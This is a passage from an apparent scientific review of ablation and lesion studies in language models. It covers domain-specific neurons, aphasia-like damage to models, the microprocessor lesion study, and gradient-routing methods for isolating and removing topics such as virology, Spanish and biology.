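The location of the ablated units also matters. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed units in the outputs of whole transformer layers. Each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers read, so zeroing one number in that total removes everything earlier layers contributed to it. Han and colleagues changed neurons inside the MLPs, which affects only what those neurons add. Ablating the running total is more likely to damage several abilities at once.

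Hanna and colleagues' concern about neurons with huge outputs also applies here, though less simply than they suggest. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a *t*-test, which divides the difference between two conditions by a measure of its variability, so a large output alone doesn't guarantee a high rank. But the selected 1% of units might still include more unusually influential ones than a random 1% usually would, so the random control doesn't rule out the problem. A better test would be to give the damaged models sums in digits. If they could still add but not write a sentence, the language units would have a selective role.

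### Patchy results for reasoning and social understanding

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same approach to look for reasoning and social units. To find reasoning units, they compared activity on 100 hard sums and 100 easy ones. To find social units, they compared activity on ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about photographs or other records that were out of date. Both kinds of story involve a false representation of the world, but only the first requires the model to keep track of what someone thinks.

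They tested the reasoning units on mathematics questions and the social units on questions about where a character would look for an object. Averaged over ten models, ablating the selected units did little more than ablating random ones:

| Test | Intact | Selected units zeroed | Random units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| Beliefs in stories | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

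The averages hide large differences between models. Phi-3.5-Mini's mathematics score fell from 40.3 to 32.1 without its reasoning units, but rose slightly after random damage. Qwen2.5-3B lost about nine points in both cases. On questions about false beliefs, Mistral-7B fell from 79.2 to 64.1 without its social units and to 69.6 after random damage. Phi-3.5-Mini fell from 50.7 to 17.8 in both cases. AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialised reasoning units in three models and specialised social units in four.

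Selecting the models that show the expected pattern has the same weakness as selecting striking patient cases. The positive cases would be more convincing if the effect held up with new localiser stories and new test questions. But the negative cases are also weak evidence. The mathematics questions had four possible answers, and two of the intact models scored within three points of the 25% expected from guessing, so they had almost no ability to lose. Ten stories of each kind may also be too few to find the right units in a network with over 100,000 candidate units.

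Han and colleagues used larger models and excluded tasks that a model couldn't do, which may be why they found a much clearer effect for formal reasoning. Social reasoning was still the weakest domain, which may be because the social tasks were diverse, because the mechanism is more widespread, or both.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the reasoning units only on mathematics and the social units only on stories. Even the successful cases therefore show that one ability was damaged, but not that the other survived.

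### A one-sided dissociation between grammars

Comparing two kinds of grammatical rule avoids some of the differences between domains. In human languages, grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases. Linguists have argued that no human language could have a rule that depends only on counting words, such as "put the negative word in fifth place". Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models use different parts to process these two kinds of rule.

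The researchers wrote three hierarchical grammars, based on phrase structure, and three linear grammars, based on word position, in each of English, Italian and Japanese. They gave each of six models ten labelled examples from a grammar and had it classify another sentence as following that grammar or not. For each grammar, they used attribution patching to find the top 1% of values in the outputs of attention and the MLPs. They pooled these values across grammars of the same kind and replaced them with their averages. The linear set was about twice as large as the hierarchical set, so they trimmed it to match the hierarchical set's size in each layer.

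In all three languages, ablating the hierarchical component set harmed judgements about hierarchical grammars more than ablating the linear set did. On linear grammars, the effects of the two ablations did not differ significantly in English (*p* = 0.73), Italian (*p* = 0.33) or Japanese (*p* = 0.06). These results show a single dissociation, although Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe the component sets as functionally distinct.

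A single resource could produce this result. The hierarchical set might be more important for judging sentences in general, with the linear grammars less sensitive to the difference. Accuracy on many of the linear tasks was also low before ablation, so it could not fall far. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, correctly judged 96% of ordinary English sentences but only 61% of sentences in reverse order, where guessing would give 50%. The overlap evidence better supports separate mechanisms, because hierarchical grammars shared significantly more parts with one another than with linear grammars.

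But the way the researchers made the incorrect sentences could explain some of that overlap. In the English hierarchical grammars, they swapped the last two words, turning "a woman reads a chapter" into "a woman reads chapter a". Every incorrect sentence therefore ends in "a" or "the", so a part of the model that detects an article at the end of a sentence would help with all three grammars. The linear grammars don't share such a clue. Incorrect sentences end in "doesn't" under one rule and in a question word under another, while under the reversal rule the correct sentences end in an article.

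Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical parts respond only to familiar text. They replaced most of the English words with invented ones, giving sentences such as "a wug ungos the snorfle". Ablating the hierarchical parts, which they had found using ordinary English, harmed judgements about hierarchical sentences with invented words more than ablating the linear parts did. This is useful evidence of specialisation because the new sentences weren't used to select the parts. However, the sentences kept the real words "a" and "the", so the hierarchical parts could still be detecting stray articles. Errors in the middle of sentences, or verbs that disagree with their subjects, would test the hierarchical interpretation better.

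The ablations were selective in the two Llama 3.1 models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2 1.5B, but not in Llama 2 7B or Qwen2 0.5B. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that specialisation may increase with the size of the model and its training data. The number of parameters can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2 1.5B showed the effect and the larger Llama 2 7B did not.

### Why the verdicts differ

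The four studies differ at nearly every step of the method:

| Study | Parts examined | Amount selected | Inputs compared | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Neurons inside MLPs | 0.1% per task | Two versions of a problem | Value from the other version |
| Hanna and colleagues | Connections between components | Enough to preserve 85% of performance | Two versions of a problem | Value from the other version, outside the circuit |
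| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Outputs of whole layers | 1% | Two broad kinds of text | Zero |
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Outputs of attention and MLPs | 1% per grammar, pooled | Correct and incorrect sentences | Mean |

The most important reason Han and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues disagree may be how much of the model they selected. The top 0.1% of neurons have the greatest estimated influence on the choice between two answers, but they are only a small part of what a task needs. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components, they needed about a quarter of the model to preserve 85% of performance. Circuits made of individual output values were closer to that size than to the much smaller circuits of connections.

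Researchers will therefore tend to find separation if they look only at the most influential neurons, and more sharing if they include enough of the model to do the task. Sharing also increases in Han and colleagues' data as their lists grow from 0.1% to 5% of neurons. They attribute this to the weaker, less specialised neurons in the longer lists, and point out that larger lists overlap more for purely mathematical reasons. Both points are fair, but weaker neurons are still part of the system if the task fails without them.

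Task choice also shifts the results in the same direction. Han and colleagues included several close variants within each domain, which raises similarity within domains. Hanna and colleagues chose a few tasks from different areas of language and reasoning, which makes each group more diverse. They also included some tasks that certain models did badly, whereas Han and colleagues filtered such tasks out. OLMo 7B, for example, got only 42% of the box-tracking questions right, so its circuit for that task may be weak evidence about a working ability.

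Han and colleagues ablated MLP neurons but no attention heads, so another large part of the model remains untested. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and two tasks might use the same heads to retrieve an earlier word, then different MLP neurons to process it. The neuron lists would then look almost separate, even though damaging the heads would impair both tasks.

Hanna and colleagues' results make this a realistic possibility. Three of the tasks with the most similar circuits require the model to retrieve something from earlier in the text: a person's name, the colour of an object, and the contents of a box. Their average overlap was 0.27, more than twice the overall median. These circuits include both attention heads and MLP layers, so the figure doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from attention. Repeating Han and colleagues' experiment, but damaging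 attention heads instead, would show whether the four domains remain separate when the damage affects the movement of information.

### Separable, specialised or modular

Han and colleagues provide good evidence of separability for language and formal reasoning. The effects are large compared with the damage to other abilities, appear in six models, and persist when the replacement method changes. The evidence for physical reasoning also supports separability, but less strongly, and the evidence for social reasoning is suggestive. None of the other studies establishes separability so directly. Hanna and colleagues kept circuits instead of removing them, AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test each set of units on the other abilities, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found a significant difference in only one direction.

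Specialisation is harder to assess. Han and colleagues measured damage on tasks that they had not used to select the neurons, and the language neurons passed this test especially well. But "language" here means a set of choices between word forms and word meanings, and the spared tasks may depend heavily on other language machinery that the method could not find. Hanna and colleagues' faithfulness scores and the experiment with invented words also suggest some specialisation for form, though the qualifications about low scores and stray articles still apply.

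None of this establishes functional modularity in the strong sense. Han and colleagues propose that models develop separate neurons because different computations would otherwise interfere, both when the model processes text and when it learns. They also note that active neurons use no extra energy in a model, so saving energy can't be the reason. Interference is a plausible explanation, but networks can also avoid it by using different directions in the activity of the same neurons, as Saha and colleagues found in smaller networks.

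Evidence is still lacking on what the parts compute and how they interact. Han and colleagues suggest that early language processing gives later reasoning systems a representation of the problem to work on, and that researchers could trace this transfer inside a model. If they are right, disrupting the language neurons that process a physics question should change the input to the physical-reasoning neurons in a predictable way, and restoring that input should restore the answer. This experiment would test the proposed division of labour itself, which accuracy scores after separate ablations can't do.

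## Aphasia-style studies of language models

Accuracy scores measure how often a damaged model fails, but not what kinds of errors it makes. If asked how to make a sandwich, one damaged model might write "bread, jam, eat", while another might write a fluent paragraph about the weather. Both answers are poor, but they suggest different kinds of damage. Several groups have tried to capture such differences with methods borrowed from research on aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. They damage a model, give it tasks like those clinicians give to patients, and classify its errors by clinical categories.

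Most of this work draws on two types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack function words and word endings, but understand speech relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, often use the wrong words, and understand speech poorly. The contrast resembles a double dissociation between grammar and meaning, which makes it tempting to look for lesions that give a model one syndrome or the other.

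Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, looked for lesions that produce aphasia-like output in a Chinese model that can describe images. They disrupted the most influential 1% of weights in each of the 224 submodules of the model's text component. They then compared its descriptions of a standard test picture with those of 51 Mandarin speakers with aphasia, using automatic measures of similarity in wording and meaning. Sixteen submodules were linked to output like Broca's aphasia, five to output like Wernicke's, and three to output like global aphasia, a severe loss of most language abilities. Wang and Li took the larger number for Broca's aphasia as a sign that it is harder to reproduce, since more of the model has to be disrupted.

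Global aphasia usually follows a large injury in patients, but it was the easiest type to simulate in the model. The model's "global" output included strings of random symbols such as "t-000}", which no patient would say. Similarity scores can show which patient group an output resembles most, but not whether the resemblance is close.

### Damage without a target syndrome

Roll and colleagues studied five models with about a billion parameters each, without searching for a particular syndrome. Each layer of these models has four weight matrices for attention and three for the feed-forward part. The researchers damaged one matrix in one layer at a time, at four levels of severity, which gave 2,528 lesions.

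Each damaged model responded to prompts for 20 tasks, such as describing a happy memory, repeating a sentence and choosing the animal with a mane from a list. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms, such as missing function words, invented words and getting stuck on a phrase.

Feed-forward lesions caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses and attention lesions in 56.8%, so the two kinds of damage were about equally harmful. To compare the kinds of symptom they caused, Roll and colleagues calculated a distance between the two profiles:

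*d* = √[(*f*₁ − *a*₁)² + (*f*₂ − *a*₂)² + … + (*f*₂₁ − *a*₂₁)²]

Here *f*₁ is how often the first symptom appeared after feed-forward damage, *a*₁ is how often it appeared after attention damage, and so on. The distance was 3.7 percentage points, about the same as the effect of raising the severity by one level. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division between feed-forward and attention matrices gave the largest distance. The symptoms therefore reflect a real division in the models' design.

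The difference between feed-forward and attention lesions is still weak evidence for separate functions. Six symptoms, including unclear meaning, stock phrases and straying off topic, scored an average of 1.25 points higher after feed-forward lesions than after attention lesions. The other 15 differed by an average of only 0.08 points, so the pattern is closer to a small single dissociation than to a crossover. It is also a tendency across many lesions. Given the symptoms of a single lesion in a model it had not seen, a classifier identified the damaged part about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

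Symptoms also varied with the depth of the damage. The model dropped function words and word endings most often after damage to the earliest layers, and several problems with meaning peaked with damage to the first half of the model. False starts and errors resembling mispronunciations peaked with damage about 60% of the way through. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues speculate that early layers settle the grammar and meaning, and later layers work out the details of the text. But these results show only where each symptom peaked, and some symptoms were rare at every depth. Phonological symptoms, which in written output are malformed words, each appeared in only 0.2% of responses on average.

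Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 samples of speech from people with and without aphasia. This table covers people's narratives and the models' longer answers, and gives the average percentage of responses that showed each symptom in a category:

| Symptoms | People | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
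| Word sounds or forms | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Loops, stock phrases, straying off topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

The damaged models look very different from patients but almost the same as the intact models, so much of the contrast with patients comes from how these models write even without damage. The models always output the most likely next word, which encourages repetitive loops even in intact models. Many of the lesions also did little harm, which lowers the average effect.

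How symptoms combine is more relevant, because a syndrome is a cluster of symptoms. In an earlier set of 306 human and 255 model texts marked by language specialists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, compared with three in the model texts. Fifty human texts and no model texts fitted the template for a classical syndrome. Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasias depend on how the brain is organised, and are not what any damaged language system would produce. They add that researchers can deliberately select some lesions whose effects resemble particular types of aphasia.

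### Damage aimed at a syndrome

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected lesions in this way and reached a more positive conclusion. (The first author is not the Wang of the 2025 study.) They compared OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, with OLMo, a similar model without experts.

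In one study, researchers trained one copy of each language model on the speech of people with Broca's aphasia and another on the speech of people with Wernicke's aphasia. They then ranked the model's parts by how much each contributed to this training, and damaged the highest-ranked parts of the original model. The largest lesions covered 2% of the parts, or about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts.

The researchers scored the damage with four adapted parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test of spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. They combined these into a score out of 100, on which anything below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 94.0 and 94.8. Larger lesions lowered the score more, and targeted lesions lowered it more than random ones of the same size. In OLMoE, lesions aimed at Wernicke's aphasia lowered the score faster than those aimed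 at Broca's. In OLMo, the scores ended up similar for both kinds of lesion.

These results don't contradict those of Roll and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Roll and colleagues damaged parts of the model without regard to the outcome and recorded individual symptoms, whereas Wang and colleagues used patients' speech to choose which parts to damage and recorded overall severity. A model that loses 10 points for comprehension gets the same total as one that loses 10 points for naming, so comparing totals shows which lesion did more harm, but not whether the lesions caused different kinds of harm. Reporting the four sections of the test separately would have been more informative, because a Broca lesion should lower spontaneous speech much more than comprehension.

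The evidence for distinct syndromes is thinner. Part of it comes from a single prompt, "How are you today?", to which OLMoE with the Broca lesion answered only "Yes", while Wernicke lesions led to repetitive or off-topic replies. A classifier used to check for the two types of aphasia assigned 80% to 95% of outputs to the intended type, but those outputs came from the copies that had learned to imitate patients, not from the damaged models.

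The parts a model uses to learn to imitate a syndrome may also differ from the parts whose loss would cause it. An actor playing someone with Broca's aphasia needs a good command of grammar to know which words to leave out. The parts that help a model learn this style could therefore be ones that handle grammar or imitation, or ones that matter for almost any text.

### Does the syndrome carry over to another task?

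A more direct approach is to search for damage that makes the model itself produce a chosen syndrome. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a search in 11 models. The researchers used two tasks from AphasiaBank, a large collection of patients' speech: telling the Cinderella story and explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They trained a classifier on people's answers to both tasks. It distinguishes ordinary speech, three groups of aphasia, and "model scrambles", such as stray brackets and endless loops.

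The extra category for scrambles matters because, in the researchers' test of a fuller version of Wang and Li's method, the classifier labelled 35 of 47 answers as scrambles and none as Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Wang and Li's original similarity measure had classified a story from an undamaged model as Broca's aphasia.

The new search has three steps:

1. Disable each attention head by itself and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier detects the target syndrome in the model's answer.
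2. Disable the top-ranked heads together, adding one at a time, until the classifier gives the target a probability above 50%.
3. Restore any heads that the model can regain without the probability falling to 50% or below.

The search targeted Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type, and it succeeded for 54 of the 66 combinations of model, task and target. With 101 of its 1,600 attention heads disabled, Llama-2-13B-chat began and ended its Cinderella story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." Experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers. Some successes are less convincing. For example, the classifier labelled "You have to ask for it!" as Broca's aphasia, but the sentence is short and grammatical.

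The researchers then tested each lesion on the task that had not been used to find it. Only one of the 54 lesions reached its target there, and the median probability of the target was 0.2%. They also tested the Broca and Wernicke lesions on five new prompts, such as describing a first job. Across these prompts and the other story task, those lesions produced the intended syndrome in only one of 184 answers.

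For one model from each family, the researchers compared the heads that the search had found on the two tasks. Nine pairs of lesions were suitable:

| Model and target | Heads, Cinderella | Heads, sandwich | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, any aphasia | 9 | 31 | 1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, Wernicke's | 244 | 188 | 92 | 38.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, any aphasia | 77 | 90 | 24 | 4.3 |
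| Llama-2-13B, Broca's | 101 | 87 | 28 | 5.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, Wernicke's | 109 | 67 | 24 | 4.6 |
| Pythia-1B, any aphasia | 8 | 15 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-1B, Broca's | 27 | 35 | 11 | 7.4 |
| Pythia-1B, Wernicke's | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, any aphasia | 73 | 67 | 14 | 5.5 |

In the median pair, the two lesions shared 31% of the smaller lesion's heads. The overlap was clearly greater than chance in five of the nine pairs, so the two searches did not find unrelated heads. But disabling only the shared heads never produced the target on either task. Disabling all the heads from both lesions produced it on both tasks in just one pair, and usually gave scrambles.

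If a set of heads handles grammar, removing it should impair grammar in a recipe as well as in a fairy tale, just as a person with Broca's aphasia struggles with both. A claim of specialisation has to pass this kind of test. Han and colleagues' language neurons passed one, but the aphasia lesions only caused a particular type of answer to a particular question.

The lesions did cause lasting general harm. The median number of correct answers to 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4. In the two Llama-2 models, every lesion reduced accuracy on world-history questions from around 70% to between 20% and 27%, where guessing would give 25%. The heads therefore mattered for much more than the chosen syndrome.

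The Broca and Wernicke lesions overlapped even within one task. For the same model and task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one. If losing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. The median rank correlation between the two effects was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Lesions for different syndromes on one task seem to overlap more than lesions for one syndrome on different tasks, although the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of lesions.

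Another experiment makes it unlikely that the classifier fails on new prompts. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity as it read patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to an undamaged model's activity as it wrote. On prompts that had not been used to choose the settings, the classifier detected the intended syndrome in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 when the same models were lesioned.

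Experts' labels showed a similar pattern, with a crossover between the two additions. After the Broca addition, experts judged 44 of 76 answers Broca-like and 9 Wernicke-like. After the Wernicke addition, they judged 13 of 77 Broca-like and 44 Wernicke-like. The models therefore contain information about how the two groups of patients speak, and adding it can make a model imitate either group. This does not show that the model has a part whose loss would cause either syndrome.

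### Patterns inherited from patients

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) also connected models to patients. They added random noise to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time, and had the model name pictures and complete sentences. They then sorted its errors into types, such as semantic ("goat" for "sheep") and phonemic ("sheeb").

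They also used data from about 200 stroke patients to build a statistical model that predicts the location of a brain injury from the mix of errors a patient makes. When they gave it the damaged language model's errors, the predicted injuries matched those of the five patients with the most similar errors better than those of randomly chosen patients in 67% of picture-naming conditions and 68% of sentence-completion conditions, where chance would give 50%. The statistical model predicted injuries along a lower brain pathway when the errors were mostly semantic and along an upper one when they were mostly phonemic.

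This looks like a dissociation inside the language model that mirrors one in the brain, but Fridriksson and colleagues caution that it may come from the patient data. Their predictor learned from people in whom semantic errors go with damage to the lower pathway, so it will tend to predict such damage for anything that makes many semantic errors. A handmade list of wrong answers with the same mix of errors would get the same prediction.

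The match with similar patients has the same weakness. The predictor learned from those patients' injuries, so its prediction for a given mix of errors should resemble the injuries of people with that mix, whatever produced the errors. Giving the predictor invented error profiles would show how much of the 67% comes from this alone. Semantic errors peaked when the noise affected layers 8 to 20. This finding doesn't depend on the predictor, so it is evidence about the language model itself, though it doesn't show that those layers specialise in meaning.

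### Reproducing a syndrome and finding a module

Error types provide information that accuracy scores don't. Researchers can use them to distinguish two lesions with the same score, or to recognize when an apparent language deficit is really a stream of symbols. Error types can also suggest what the lesioned part does. If a lesion removes word endings but leaves word choice intact, researchers can look for a step that adds endings and test it directly.

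A syndrome is a poorer guide to a model's parts, because different mechanisms can produce the same symptoms. Plaut and Shallice's reading networks, for example, reproduced opposite reading deficits without a separate part for each kind of word. In the newer attention-head experiments, the target syndrome disappeared in 53 of 54 cases when the researchers restored the heads' normal output while the model read the prompt and disabled them only while it wrote the answer. The syndrome therefore depended on disrupting how the model processed the request. In Broca's aphasia, by contrast, understanding is relatively preserved and the main difficulty is in speaking.

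Even in people, a syndrome need not correspond to one module. Fridriksson and colleagues note that neighbouring brain regions share a blood supply, so strokes often damage them together. Some symptoms may therefore occur together because of where the blood vessels run. A language model has no blood supply to group symptoms in this way, so a lesion that reproduced the whole syndrome could be combining several unrelated faults.

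Searching for a set of heads that produces a chosen syndrome when disabled adds a selection problem. Even Pythia-1B, the model with the fewest heads (128), has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible sets to disable. Finding one that gives a Broca-like answer to one question shows that such a set exists, but little about how the model normally produces language. The equivalent of Juola and Plunkett's "words with even parity" would be to run the same search for a style with no clinical meaning, such as answers in which most words begin with a vowel.

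## Tests on systems whose organisation is known

Researchers who ablate an ordinary language model have no independent description of its parts against which to check the result. Chater and Ganis had one for their flip-flop, but that circuit has only seven gates. Some larger systems also have a known organisation. A microprocessor that runs video games has no part for any particular game, so a double dissociation between two games would falsely suggest that each had its own module. Researchers have also trained language models to keep chosen knowledge in removable parts, and these models show what happens when an ablation removes a real module.

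### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari Video Game System. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors, which made an accurate simulation possible. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation. They fixed one transistor at a time in the "on" position, started each game, and checked whether the system drew the first picture.

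| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

In a simulated microprocessor, disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong, and disabling another stops only Space Invaders. This is a double dissociation, but Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding two numbers, which any game can use.

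A general-purpose circuit can still matter for only one game in a test like this. If Donkey Kong subtracts before drawing its first picture and the other two games don't subtract until later, a fault in the subtraction circuit will prevent only Donkey Kong from starting. The games are separable because different faults stop different games, but no transistor is specialised for any one game. Jonas and Kording think the pattern is unlikely to generalise to other games, and claims of specialisation usually fail for this reason.

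The full counts are less misleading than the 186 striking cases. Of the 1,946 transistors that mattered for at least one game, 80% mattered for all three and fewer than 10% for only one. Someone who looked at all the lesions would correctly conclude that the games share most of their circuitry.

The chip does have modules, including registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. One could object that the experiment used the wrong tasks and lesions that were too small, and Jonas and Kording accept much of this. They write that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, or if they had controlled exactly which instructions it was running. They also grant that removing something as large as the separate graphics chip might reveal a rough division of functions. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the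 computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage, selects the few with a specific video problem, and finds that they all have damage to the video card. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the display needs the video card.

Both papers object that locating a function is only a first step towards understanding how the machine works. Choosing the tasks is also difficult in practice. Engineers know that processors add numbers, so they can write a program that does little else. Nobody has a list of a language model's basic operations, and a category such as "social reasoning" may combine many operations, as a video game does, rather than being a single one like addition. Lesions are therefore better for testing a proposed division than for discovering one. Jonas and Kording similarly say that they could have searched for adders if they had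 known the chip contained them.

### Choosing where knowledge goes

Researchers can create modules in a neural network by controlling which weights learn from which text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general method for this. Ordinary training lets every weight change in response to every example, but gradient routing blocks some of these changes. In a simple version, the rule for each weight *w* is:

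change in *w* = −*η* × *m* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the error on the current example and *η* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The mask *m* is 1 if the weight may learn from this example and 0 if it may not. To collect knowledge of virology in a designated group of neurons, a researcher sets *m* to 0 for all weights outside that group whenever the text is about virology. Those weights still help to predict the text, but they don't learn from it. After training, the researcher deletes the designated neurons.

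Leaving virology out of the training data, which is called data filtering, would be simpler. But labels are expensive and imperfect, and the whole network can learn from any virology text the filter misses. Gradient routing is less sensitive to missing labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

A toy network with two weights shows how absorption works. The network should output 1 on virology text, and its output is the sum of a general weight *g* and a designated weight *v*, which both start at 0. Training on labelled examples has raised *v* to 0.8, so the network outputs 0.8 on an unlabelled virology example, an error of 0.2. Repeated training on this example, which may change both weights, raises each by 0.1. When the researcher deletes *v*, the network outputs only 0.1 on virology text. If *v* had not contributed to the prediction, *g* would have had to rise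 to 1.

If this explanation is right, absorption should fail when the designated part is inactive on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with DEMix, an older design that processes each kind of text with a separate expert. They trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove the ability to predict stories about forests. Unlabelled forest stories went to DEMix's general expert, which learned about forests from them. Unless every forest story was labelled, deleting the forest expert improved predictions on forest stories. With incomplete labels, gradient routing removed more of this ability than even data filtering did, but it also harmed performance on other stories more.

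A larger experiment shows that the first result of an ablation can mislead. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They measured loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about biological hazards and by 1.94 on general text, so by this measure the neurons mattered slightly more for general text.

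The researchers then trained the damaged model on general text for 32 steps and on two virology examples for 20 steps. This brought the loss to within 0.03 of its original level on general text, but left it 0.18 above that level on the hazard text. Most of the general damage was therefore easy to repair, probably because the other neurons had always worked alongside the designated ones and adapted to their output, so that deleting the designated neurons caused the kind of disruption Li and Janson call spoofing. Someone who did not know about the routing and stopped after the ablation would have had no reason to suspect a virology module.

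### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) that prepares the network for the deletion. It designates some attention heads as well as MLP neurons, and treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Training text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
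| Labelled as the target topic | All | Designated part only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as general | All except the designated part | All except the designated part |

The last row is the important addition because the network regularly has to predict general text without the designated part, so it can't learn to rely on that part for general text.

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish. The designated part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each block. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter would have, but the model's English was slightly worse, about equal to that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

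The researchers also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. They estimated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to match the SGTM model's Spanish performance after the deletion, and divided that by the amount of unlabelled Spanish text in SGTM's training data. In one case, a model that had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or word fragments) was only as good at Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000, so the leakage was about 0.7%. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. By the same measure, a filter's leakage is always 100%, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

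Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

In the second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels were incomplete because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its final performance on the related subjects fell between theirs, so it had kept some chemistry and medicine while learning less biology from articles on those subjects. SGTM also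 wasted the equivalent of 5% to 6% of the computing power used in training.

A model's loss on biology text can be high even if the model retains much of its knowledge of biology, because it may assign too little probability to biological words. A simple adjustment to those probabilities would then restore much of its performance. Shilov and colleagues made such an adjustment before measuring the loss. This control has the same purpose as the pointing test that ruled out trouble with speaking in KF's case.

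### Relearning as a test of removal

A model that fails after an ablation may have lost the relevant knowledge, or it may still have most of it but be unable to use it. Further training on the topic helps to tell these possibilities apart. A little training should restore performance if most of the knowledge remains, but relearning should take about as long as learning the topic for the first time if the knowledge is gone. Researchers can measure that first-time learning in a similar model never trained on the topic.

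Shilov and colleagues trained their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps each one took to match an ordinary model's performance on biology. They included representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a fully trained model's internal activity on the unwanted topic.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
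| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU had evidently left most of the knowledge in place. The SGTM model took as long to recover as a model that had never seen the biology articles or the related ones. Part of this delay may be because the SGTM model was slightly worse in general, which would slow its learning of anything. When the researchers compared it with filtered models from earlier in training that performed equally poorly, its later progress matched that of the model trained with the weak filter. But the gap between RMU and the other three methods is far too large for this general weakness to explain.

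Relearning speed also helps show where knowledge is stored. If deleting one part makes a model relearn a topic as slowly as one that never learned it, the other parts can't contain much that is useful for that topic. Accuracy straight after an ablation can't establish this, because losing one small but essential link may make a network fail a task completely.

### Sixteen models in one

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several modules at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons to every MLP layer for each restricted topic. Text on a topic always updates that topic's module and sometimes updates the general weights too, with a probability the researchers choose. During training on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes active, so the general weights learn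 to work with or without it.

The researchers measured performance by the compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match this performance / that model's full training

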